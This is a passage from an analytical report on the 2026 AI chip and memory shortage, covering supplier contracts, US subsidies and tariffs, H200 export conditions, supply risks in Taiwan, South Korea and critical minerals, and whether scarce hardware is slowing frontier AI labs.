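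Contract length also matters, because a one-year order gives a memory maker little reason to start a fab that will open in three years. SK Hynix's five-year agreements cover construction and some of the production that follows.

Contracts also discourage duplicate orders, but a customer may still order more memory than it expects to need, because running out could cost it far more than paying for some unused memory. This is the newsvendor rule applied to the customer, so even binding contracts can call for more memory than customers will most likely need.

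The protection for suppliers is only partial. The $32 billion that customers have committed to Micron, for example, would cover less than eight months of the company's planned capital spending. A promise to pay in 2029 is worth little if the customer is bankrupt by then, so take-or-pay contracts are least reliable in a credit crisis, when suppliers would need them most. Cash deposits are safer because the supplier already has the money.

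## Government measures and the risk of sudden interruption

Subsidies, like customers' deposits, encourage suppliers to build more. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. According to CSIS, Micron won more than $6 billion of this and SK Hynix more than $450 million. TSMC won $6.6 billion. Each company receives its grant in installments as its project reaches agreed milestones.

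A tax credit is worth more than these grants. It pays back 35% of the cost of an American chip factory and its machines, so the owner of a $20 billion fab would get back $7 billion. Under the tax law of 2025, companies have to start construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, which may be one reason SK Hynix broke ground in August and TSMC began another fab in December.

| Plant | Product | Planned production |
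|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Wafers for Blackwell and other chips | Already in volume |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | N3 wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometer wafers | Before 2030 |
| Micron, first new fab in Idaho | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Second half of 2029 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM | 2030 |

The date for TSMC's third fab comes from SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, a forum copy of an article from October 2025. TSMC has since moved its second fab forward, so the third may open sooner too. The Indiana date is for mass production and comes from Lee's *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026). Parekh, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the plant will open in 2028.

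The sums that politicians announce are less reliable than these dates. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026). On December 4, President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth Arizona fab, and *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a further $100 billion and a potential total of $365 billion. But TSMC said the total was still $265 billion, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026), and the latest formal statements in *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) give the same figure. The further $100 billion reported in December is probably the July increase counted again.

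### Do subsidies add supply or move it?

A subsidized fab adds to the world's supply only if the company would not have built the same capacity somewhere else. The tax credit can lead a company to build more by making idle capacity less costly. Suppose each unit of capacity costs a supplier 3 and brings in 4 if customers use it. The supplier gains 1 on a unit it needs and loses 3 on one it doesn't, so under the newsvendor rule it builds for the 25th percentile of demand. If the government pays 35% of the cost, the gain rises to 2.05 and the loss falls to 1.95. The supplier then builds for the 51st percentile, which in the earlier example is 151,000 wafers a month instead of 125,000.

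Subsidies have a smaller effect because fabs cost more to build and run in the United States than in Taiwan. They also do little to relieve TSMC's shortage of cleanrooms and machines. An EUV machine installed in Arizona, for example, is unavailable for Tainan. So far, the subsidies have probably moved more processor wafer production than they have added.

Most of TSMC's expansion is still in Taiwan. 张 quotes C.C. Wei as saying in October that the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six abroad. TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas. In 2025 Wei expected Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips once the plants planned at that time were complete.

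American memory production is much smaller. The country has one commercial memory plant, a Micron fab in Virginia that makes older chips for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment. CSIS says that Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States and that federal support should raise the share to 10% in the next decade.

The 10% target could refer to Micron's own output or to the world's supply of advanced memory. When the Commerce Department announced Micron's grant, it used nearly the same percentages for the American share of world supply. Micron sells roughly a quarter of the world's DRAM, so 10% of its own output would be only about 2.5% of world supply. The Commerce Department's version is probably right, because Micron has said it wants to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, which would be about 10% of world supply. Even then, about 90% of the world's memory would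 still come from other countries in the mid-2030s.

American policies can also work against each other. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in Marcy, New York. SK Hynix hoped to pay for them partly with profits from expanding its plant in Dalian, China, but it couldn't get licenses to send more American machines there. Solidigm has canceled the New York plants, according to Lee. They would have made flash rather than HBM, but flash is also scarce.

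### A stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with grants that Intel had already won but not yet received, so Intel got no more money than it had been promised, but got it sooner and with fewer conditions.

The government's stake in Intel adds to chip supply only if it helps the company win customers, and most of the orders Intel could win are for future designs. Officials can encourage American companies to use Intel, and a tariff on imported chips would give those companies a financial reason to do so. The government would then profit as a shareholder from its own tariff, which is an awkward position for a regulator.

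### The chip tariff that spares data centers

Importers have paid a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips since January 15, 2026. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The order, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centers, startups, research, repairs and several other uses.

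White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that the tariff applies mostly to chips that enter the United States on their way to another country. Supply Chain Dive names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips it covers. The tariff is part of a deal that lets Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for a 25% payment to the government. Clifford's *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (2026) also notes this link. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the H200s have to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can collect the money as an import duty. Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the order prevents this.

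The tariff has therefore had almost no effect on American supply, but the effect would be large if Trump ended the exemption for data centers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that computer imports worth $143.2 billion entered the country almost untouched by the tariff in the first half of 2026. A 25% duty on all of them would have cost $35.8 billion, or about $72 billion a year. That yearly cost exceeds the cash that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together had left after capital spending in the year to September, although other companies would have paid part of it.

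In June, the Computer and Communications Industry Association published a higher estimate, which Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. The association estimated $90 billion a year in costs and about $450 billion of planned data center capacity canceled, delayed or built in other countries. It represents some of the largest buyers of AI chips, so it has a reason to choose pessimistic assumptions. But its annual cost is not far above the $72 billion that comes from simply applying the duty to recent imports.

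A tariff would make each AI chip in an American data center more expensive, but it would not reduce the number of chips the world can make while parts are scarce. Companies would respond by putting more chips in Canada, Malaysia or the Gulf. American labs could still use those chips over the internet, so the tariff would probably do less damage to them than to data center construction in the United States, unless it left their cloud suppliers short of money.

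### A broader tariff

The January order describes a second phase with "significant" tariffs on more semiconductors, chipmaking machines and products that contain chips. Companies that invest in American production would pay less. The order also required the Commerce Secretary to update Trump on the data center market by July 1, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. Commerce had not published an update by August 27, according to Stan, though Trump may have received one privately.

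In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad tariff was coming and would exempt companies that commit to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. After the Arizona ceremony on December 4, Trump threatened companies without American plants with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, but as of December 6 he had not imposed them.

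The details of the exemption from the Section 232 duty will matter more than the duty's rate. Under a trade agreement from January 2026, a Taiwanese company building an American fab may import up to 2.5 times that fab's planned capacity without paying the duty. If TSMC were building capacity for 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona, it could import the equivalent of 250,000 a month duty-free, nearly twice its N3 output at the end of 2025. Similar terms would leave memory makers more exposed to the duty, since SK Hynix is building only a packaging plant in the United States.

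Other tariffs cover countries instead of products.

| Measure | Countries | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 301, forced labor | 60 economies, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 10–12.5% | In force since July 24, 2026 |
| Section 301, excess industrial capacity | 14 economies, including the same three | Up to 25% for South Korea, a further 20% for China | Proposed in November 2026 |

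The forced-labor duties affect electronics and assembly exporters, according to Hsiao's *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (2026). The excess-capacity duties would mostly respect the limits in existing trade agreements, but the government could still change them, according to Stevenson's *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs* (2026). In its case against South Korea, the US Trade Representative complains that the country's companies have more than 70% of the world's DRAM market. It is odd to call this excess capacity in a year when buyers cannot get enough DRAM.

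Tariffs are also a slow way to get new memory plants. A company that started building an American memory plant now would open it around mid-2029, after Trump's term ends that January. It would pay the tariff throughout construction, and the next president might then abolish the tariff. Meanwhile, memory makers that have sold all their output would pass most of the cost on to their customers.

A patent dispute could restrict imports much more abruptly. *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the US International Trade Commission has opened an investigation that could block imports of server memory and HBM, which Netlist, a small California company, says infringe its patents. Such cases usually take well over a year, and the president can overturn the commission's order, so a settlement is more likely than an import ban.

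### The condition on H200 exports

To protect American supply, the US rules that allow H200 sales to China require exporters to show that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to customers in the United States. The rules also limit the computing power an exporter can ship to China to half of what it sells to American customers through the same product.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests testing the condition by converting chips into the parts they use. The example below does this for a million new H200s, assuming that 70% of the processor dies work and that 28 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer.

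| Part | Needed for a million H200s | Rough annual supply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 141 million gigabytes | 4.3 billion gigabytes | 3.3% |
| CoWoS packaging | 36,000 wafers | 1.2 million wafers | 3% |
| Processor wafers, 3 and 5 nanometers | 24,000 wafers | 4 million wafers | 0.6% |

An inspector would then ask which of these parts were scarce when the factories used them, roughly 8 to 16 weeks before the chips shipped. If CoWoS lines had spare capacity, using 3% of their total capacity did not reduce the supply for other buyers. But if buyers were already taking all the HBM they could get, the 141 million gigabytes left less for other chips. That memory could supply about 490,000 B300s, which have slightly more computing power than a million H200s. On these numbers, the exporter would fail the test because of memory, even though it used hardly any of the world's processor wafers.

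Selling the H200s that Nvidia already had in stock uses no new parts unless Nvidia builds more to replace them. Even if TSMC has spare capacity, an order for H200s could give it a reason to convert fewer 5-nanometer machines to N3.

Epoch AI's data can show roughly how much American customers could lose, but they can't prove that an exporter met the condition. The effect of a million chips is about 3%, which is smaller than the uncertainty in many of the quarterly estimates. The government would need to see Nvidia's actual orders with TSMC and the memory makers to check whether Nvidia had turned down or delayed American orders while building H200s for China.

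### Should American companies buy Chinese memory?

China's two large memory makers are CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, and YMTC, which makes flash. Apple wants to use their chips in some consumer products, and members of Congress say other American technology companies are looking into it too. The industry associations that appealed to the government for help also want it to direct more of the existing memory to consumer products and remove rules that limit global supply.

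Apple's best argument is that a phone doesn't need memory from a trusted supplier as much as a military system or a power plant does. If Apple used CXMT chips in phones it sells in China, that could leave more Korean and American memory for other buyers. CSIS describes a proposal to allow Chinese chips only in products for the Chinese market, which would keep them out of American homes and offices.

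SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron argue that government intervention would distort the market and could make the shortage worse. They have a financial interest in opposing it, since they are earning exceptional profits from the shortage, but they have a reasonable point about investment. Past booms ended in gluts that bankrupted much of the industry, and a company that fears a glut of subsidized Chinese memory in 2029 will build less capacity now.

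The security objection is that Apple's orders would help CXMT grow. CXMT already supplies Huawei, and the skills it needs for ordinary DRAM are also the basis for HBM, which Chinese AI companies badly need. A large foreign customer would bring CXMT money and years of demanding technical feedback. Buying from CXMT would also risk dependence on a supply that China could later cut off.

Much of the dispute depends on whether CXMT has chips to spare. The three established companies control 95% of world supply, according to CSIS, leaving about 5% for all the others. If CXMT is already selling everything it makes, Apple's purchases would push its Chinese customers toward Samsung and SK Hynix without adding to the world's memory supply. Apple would get real relief only if its orders led CXMT to build more, which the security critics want to prevent. A rule limiting the chips to phones sold in China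 would not remove this conflict.

US law complicates Apple's purchases of CXMT and YMTC chips without banning them outright. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon briefly removed them in February 2026 without explanation, then put them back. The list restricts what the Defense Department buys, not what Apple buys. YMTC is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and CXMT is subject to a separate export rule, Section 744.23. These rules restrict the transfer of American technology to the two companies, which matters to Apple because a customer that helps a supplier adapt a chip usually has to share technical information, and that may require a license. From December 2027, another law will bar federal agencies from buying many products that contain CXMT or YMTC chips, so Apple would have to keep phones with those chips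 separate from the ones it sells to the government.

### Why a sudden stop is different

In a slow shortage, factories keep running and buyers can plan around higher prices, but a sudden interruption takes away supply that companies were counting on. Existing AI chips would keep working, so chatbots and agents would not disappear immediately, but the labs would grow more slowly.

If computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, a three-month halt in deliveries would leave it about 21% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a one-year halt would leave it 62% lower. The actual loss could be larger, because factories may need months to recover.

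### Taiwan

An interruption in Taiwan would be the most serious because it would stop several production steps at once. TSMC, which has about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, makes all its N3 wafers and does all its CoWoS packaging there. The island is also one of Micron's main centers of DRAM production. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force.

A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging any fabs. Finished chips are light and leave by air, but Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, mostly by sea. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and the island stores enough for about 11 days. The government could ration power and give priority to the fabs, but they also need imported chemicals and spare parts. A wafer spends up to 20 weeks in production, so even a short power failure can ruin months of work.

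In a war, missiles could destroy the fabs, and workers might be unable to reach them. Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that a decisive American lead in AI would increase this danger, because China's best response might be to destroy TSMC. He would therefore let Chinese companies buy from TSMC, so that China depends on it too. But a government willing to start a war over Taiwan has already accepted enormous economic losses. Selling more chips to China also gives it a larger stock to use afterward.

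So far, the interruptions have been short. China's military has held several large exercises around Taiwan since August 2022. Some rehearsed a blockade, but none halted chip exports. A strong earthquake in April 2024 did more direct damage, but TSMC had most of its machines running again within about a day.

There is no good substitute yet for Taiwan's chip manufacturing. Even TSMC's Arizona chips depend on packaging in Taiwan, and moving a design to Intel or Samsung would take about a year and a half. Stocks, mainly chips already at server factories outside Taiwan, might last a few weeks.

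Thompson also thinks that companies are unlikely to pay for insurance against a war that may never happen. The premium is not very high, however. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost 5–20% more than chips from Taiwan. Because wafers are a small part of component costs, even a 20% increase would add less than 3% to the total. But an Arizona wafer provides little protection until the United States also has packaging and a supply of HBM.

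### South Korea

A stoppage in South Korea would mainly cause a shortage of memory chips. Korean companies hold more than 70% of the DRAM market and account for 51% of flash sales, according to the US Trade Representative. The risk to ordinary DRAM is somewhat lower than these figures suggest, because SK Hynix makes much of its DRAM in Wuxi, China. AI is more exposed, because SK Hynix and Samsung together make about four-fifths of the world's HBM, mostly in South Korea.

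If that HBM disappeared, TSMC could keep packaging AI chips until its stocks ran out, which would probably take weeks rather than months in a market this tight. After that, Micron's HBM would be enough for about a fifth of normal output. If designers cut the memory on each chip by a third, as some are already doing, output would rise to about 30% of normal.

War with North Korea is the extreme case, but South Korea's fabs have kept operating through several smaller shocks. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed, including hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers. The chipmakers used their stocks and found other suppliers. Neither Samsung's first large strike, in July 2024, nor the president's brief imposition of martial law that December had much visible effect on output.

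### Helium and energy after the Iran war

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, as a by-product of natural gas, and South Korea buys a large part of its supply there. Qatar ships the helium, and the gas that Taiwan and South Korea burn in their power stations, through the Strait of Hormuz, along Iran's coast. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 put both supplies at risk.

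Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, and no other gas works as well for this. Helium is difficult to stockpile. Companies ship it as a liquid at about −269°C, and it slowly boils off, so a container is usable for only about six weeks. Chipmakers can buy from the United States, the largest producer, or from Algeria, and they can recycle some of what they use.

The fabs kept running during the war. TSMC's revenue kept growing, and SK Hynix expected to ship much more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. Helium and gas could still have been scarce. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a wafer, so a fab can pay many times the usual price for it, and other users, such as laboratories and party shops, give it up first.

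Something similar happened with neon, which chipmakers use in the lasers of older lithography machines. Two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon closed after Russia's invasion in 2022. Prices rose sharply, but chipmakers had stocks and learned to use less, so production continued.

Energy is harder to replace than neon or helium. A fab can recycle both gases, but if the closure of a strait left Taiwan short of fuel for several weeks, offering a higher price would not get tankers through.

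### Gallium, rare earths and other Chinese materials

China refines most of the world's supply of several minor metals that chipmakers and their suppliers need.

| Material | Use in AI hardware | China's approximate share of supply | Chinese export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power chips, lasers | 99% of new gallium | Licenses since August 2023; ban on sales to the United States from December 2024 |
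| Germanium | Optical fiber | 60% | Same as gallium |
| Indium | Lasers for optical links | 70% | Licenses for indium phosphide since February 2025 |
| Rare earths | Magnets in motors, coatings inside etching machines | 90% of refining | Licenses for seven of them since April 2025 |

In October 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced logic and memory chips. The controls would have applied even to some foreign products containing only small amounts of Chinese material, potentially including ASML's machines. The next month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, China suspended the new controls for a year. It also suspended its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, but kept its older licensing requirements. Manufacturers still have little reason to stop looking for other suppliers, because the new controls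 are suspended for only a year.

The controls have raised prices and delayed deliveries, but chip production has continued to grow. AXT, an American company that makes indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, lost sales in 2025 while it waited for export permits. Few other companies supply these wafers, and the lasers in optical links depend on them.

Gallium is much easier to stockpile than helium. The United States uses roughly 20 tons of gallium a year. At $1,000 a kilogram, a year's supply would cost about $20 million, less than seven Blackwell racks. The gallium would also have to be stored where it is used, and factories in Taiwan and Japan make many of the parts that contain it. New refineries can also replace Chinese supply. Gallium is a by-product of making aluminum, and plants outside China could extract more of it within a few years if buyers guaranteed a price. Replacing Chinese rare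 earths takes longer, because separating rare earths requires large chemical plants and experience that few companies outside China have.

On the day he ordered the chip tariff, Trump signed a second order that imposed no duty on critical minerals and told officials to negotiate supply agreements with other countries, according to Perkins Coie's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026). A tariff would have made the minerals more expensive before American refineries could supply them.

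## Whether scarce hardware slows frontier AI development

Frontier labs use AI chips to test research ideas, train models and run them for customers. A lab that cannot get enough chips has to do less of at least one of these. The effect on its progress depends on what it cuts and how much of the shortage it can offset with better methods.

### What labs do with their chips

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They include rented chips, which make up nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity.

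| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the two companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which ads and posts to show. OpenAI's growth is easier to follow because the company has disclosed how much electricity its data centers can draw. Its computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

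OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In 2024 research got the larger share, and Epoch AI estimates that most of that year's research computing went to experiments, not to the final training of released models. Researchers usually can't tell on paper whether a new training method will work better, so they train small models with and without it and compare the results. They repeat promising tests at a larger scale because some improvements disappear as models grow.

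The final training run combines the methods that worked. Its size follows from simple multiplication:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

SpaceXAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak and achieves 30% of that, a run of this size needs about 210,000 chips for 90 days. With half as many chips, it would take six months. That many H100s would have been about 12% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, so a lab of that size can protect its most important training run even in a severe shortage, though its experiments and customers are more likely to be affected.

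Labs also use inference, or running models, to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Every attempt requires inference, so a lab with too few chips for inference has fewer attempts to use in training.

### How a short lab chooses

Suppose a lab has a million H100-equivalents, half for research and half for customers, and its customers suddenly want 50% more computing power. If the lab serves them all, the research share drops from 500,000 H100-equivalents to 250,000. If it turns them away, it loses revenue that would have paid for the next chips. It can also ration use, raise prices, steer customers to a smaller model or rent chips from someone else.

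Labs have mostly responded to hardware shortages by rationing access to their products. In February 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs". The company first released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month, then to those on cheaper plans about a week later. In March, OpenAI delayed a new image generator for free users and limited how many images people could make. Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, partly because some of them ran Claude Code around the clock.

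The two OpenAI delays lasted days, and all three measures affected customers. They are good evidence that labs were short of chips but weak evidence that research slowed, since a lab may limit customers' use to keep chips for research. No lab has publicly said that a chip shortage delayed the training of a frontier model by months.

Anthropic's shortage in 2026 was more serious. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* attributes it to Anthropic underestimating demand. In February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company was spending somewhat less than some rivals and presented this as the responsible choice. By May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025,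 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

If Anthropic's $15 billion paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, about twice the average rent for an H100. The actual price is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. The total included $5 billion in commitments for short-term capacity, which cost much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. Anthropic probably would not have paid this much extra for chips it could easily do without. The later report that it returned some chips to SpaceX suggests its need had become less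 urgent by November.

The Colossus deal shifted chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, equivalent to almost half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, but added none to the American total. American AI development benefits only if Anthropic uses the chips better than SpaceXAI would have. A shortage at one lab therefore doesn't necessarily mean the country is short of chips, especially when a rival has some to spare.

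### The trillion-dollar cluster

In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI argued that labs' computing power would soon grow more slowly. Companies are unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars at once, because nobody knows how much the resulting models will earn. They prefer to scale up in steps, releasing a product and checking the returns before deciding on the next step. But each step takes longer than the last. A lab can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year and building a data center for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. An investment of $300 billion may require a new fab, which Epoch AI expects to take four to five years.

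Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. It applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much, so on the existing trend OpenAI would reach it in:

ln(67) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

Counting from mid-2025, that is late 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI put the date at around 2035.

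The five-year delay is larger than it first seems it should be. A 67-fold increase is only about 1.8 factors of ten, so the lead time at the end is 1.8 years longer than at the start. Adding that once moves the date to 2032. Epoch AI says the delays accumulate but does not give a formula. One reading that reproduces its answer is that each 2.2-fold step, which used to take a year, now takes a year plus all the lead time added so far. Each step is about a third of a factor of ten and so adds about four months. After n steps, the total time is:

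years = n + 0.17 × n²

With n = 5.3, this gives 5.3 + 4.9 = 10.2 years, or 2035.

The result depends heavily on the assumed lead time. Near the end of the essay, Epoch AI says the increase might plausibly be "4 months instead of 8 months" for each factor of ten, although it uses a year everywhere else. The same formula gives these dates:

| Added lead time for each tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster |
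|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Mid-2032 |
| 8 months | Early 2034 |
| 12 months | Late 2035 |

In the essay's own data, lead times rise from roughly zero at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion. That is about 12 to 15 months for each tenfold increase in dollars, so the data fit 12 months better than eight.

A more serious problem is the assumption that companies wait for the results of one step before starting the next. If they overlap their projects, the longer lead time delays them only once, and the date is 2032 even with a full year for each factor of ten. Companies were overlapping projects in 2026. Meta was building Hyperion before Prometheus had reached full size, and memory buyers were signing contracts into the 2030s.

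OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The formula above implies that its computing should only have doubled in the first year. Some of the extra spending may have gone to higher rents rather than more capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May. If OpenAI paid that much more for everything, triple the money would buy 2.3 times as many GPU-hours, still slightly above the old trend.

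One year is a weak test, however. Companies decided in 2024 and 2025 to build the data centers that opened in 2026, and Epoch AI expected the effect to grow with scale. It also expected labs to keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Slower growth in total capacity would affect new models only after that.

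### Taking chips from everyone else

In May 2026, Epoch AI made a different argument for a slowdown. It argued that the frontier labs use much less of the world's AI computing capacity than people often assume. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the working capacity at the end of 2025, and the five largest labs probably had less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image and video generators, and much else.

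Labs can therefore grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's illustration starts with a 20% share for the two leaders and assumes that their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share after t years is then:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The labs' share of the world's total supply doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, the labs can hardly grow faster than the total supply. For them to keep quadrupling their capacity, capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already making the economy grow dramatically faster.

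The assumption about world capacity now looks generous, because capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. If the labs still quadruple their capacity each year, their share of the world total grows about 1.54-fold a year. It would reach 40% in 1.6 years and 80% in a little over three, around the middle of 2029. But the labs may not grow that fast. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year.

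The limit would probably start to affect them before 80%. Google and Meta earn a great deal from the chips they use to choose ads and videos, and would give them up only for a very high price. A lab that needs another 10% of the world's chips has to outbid the most profitable of the remaining users.

Epoch AI's argument also helps explain why a severe shortage in 2026 did so little visible damage to the leading labs. They had the money to take a growing share of the supply, and smaller buyers went without. The labs' rapid growth is therefore poor evidence that the world was making enough chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand.

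### Capacity is still growing quickly

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the boom had just begun and the starting point was low. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

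Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually slow to that rate, which would still multiply the world's capacity by almost 16 in three years.

The capacity to run agents has grown even faster, 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Much of the scarce HBM supply in 2026 went into this added capacity.

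Demand may be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens people want, at current prices, grows about tenfold a year. Its evidence was the number of tokens that Google and other companies process, which is a rough guide because it counts tokens from small and large models together. If the world can produce five times as many tokens as people want, and supply grows 4.6-fold a year while demand grows tenfold, demand catches up in about two years. At the 3.4-fold growth in supply that Epoch AI estimated in May, it takes 18 months.

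In that case, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those users might not lose much, because small models improve quickly. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain little of this, since they have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. Even in a ninefold fall, smaller models, better software and lower profit margins account for nearly a factor of seven.

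When the same results take less computing power, a lab can serve its customers with fewer chips and free some for research. This helps less with the largest experiments, because frontier researchers are trying to do what no model has done before, so they cannot substitute a model that needs less computing power.

### Time horizons

If the hardware shortage were holding back frontier models, their progress should have slowed in 2025 and 2026. The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives models a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

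From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, calculated growth of about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because labs could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small part of their computing. The slowdown had not appeared by November, but the forecast also covers 2027.

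*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with allowance for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so models passed through that range easily. A tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours is a much larger improvement than one from three minutes to 30. The best models were already past 30 minutes by early 2025, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks cannot explain their rapid progress since then.

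More importantly, success on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

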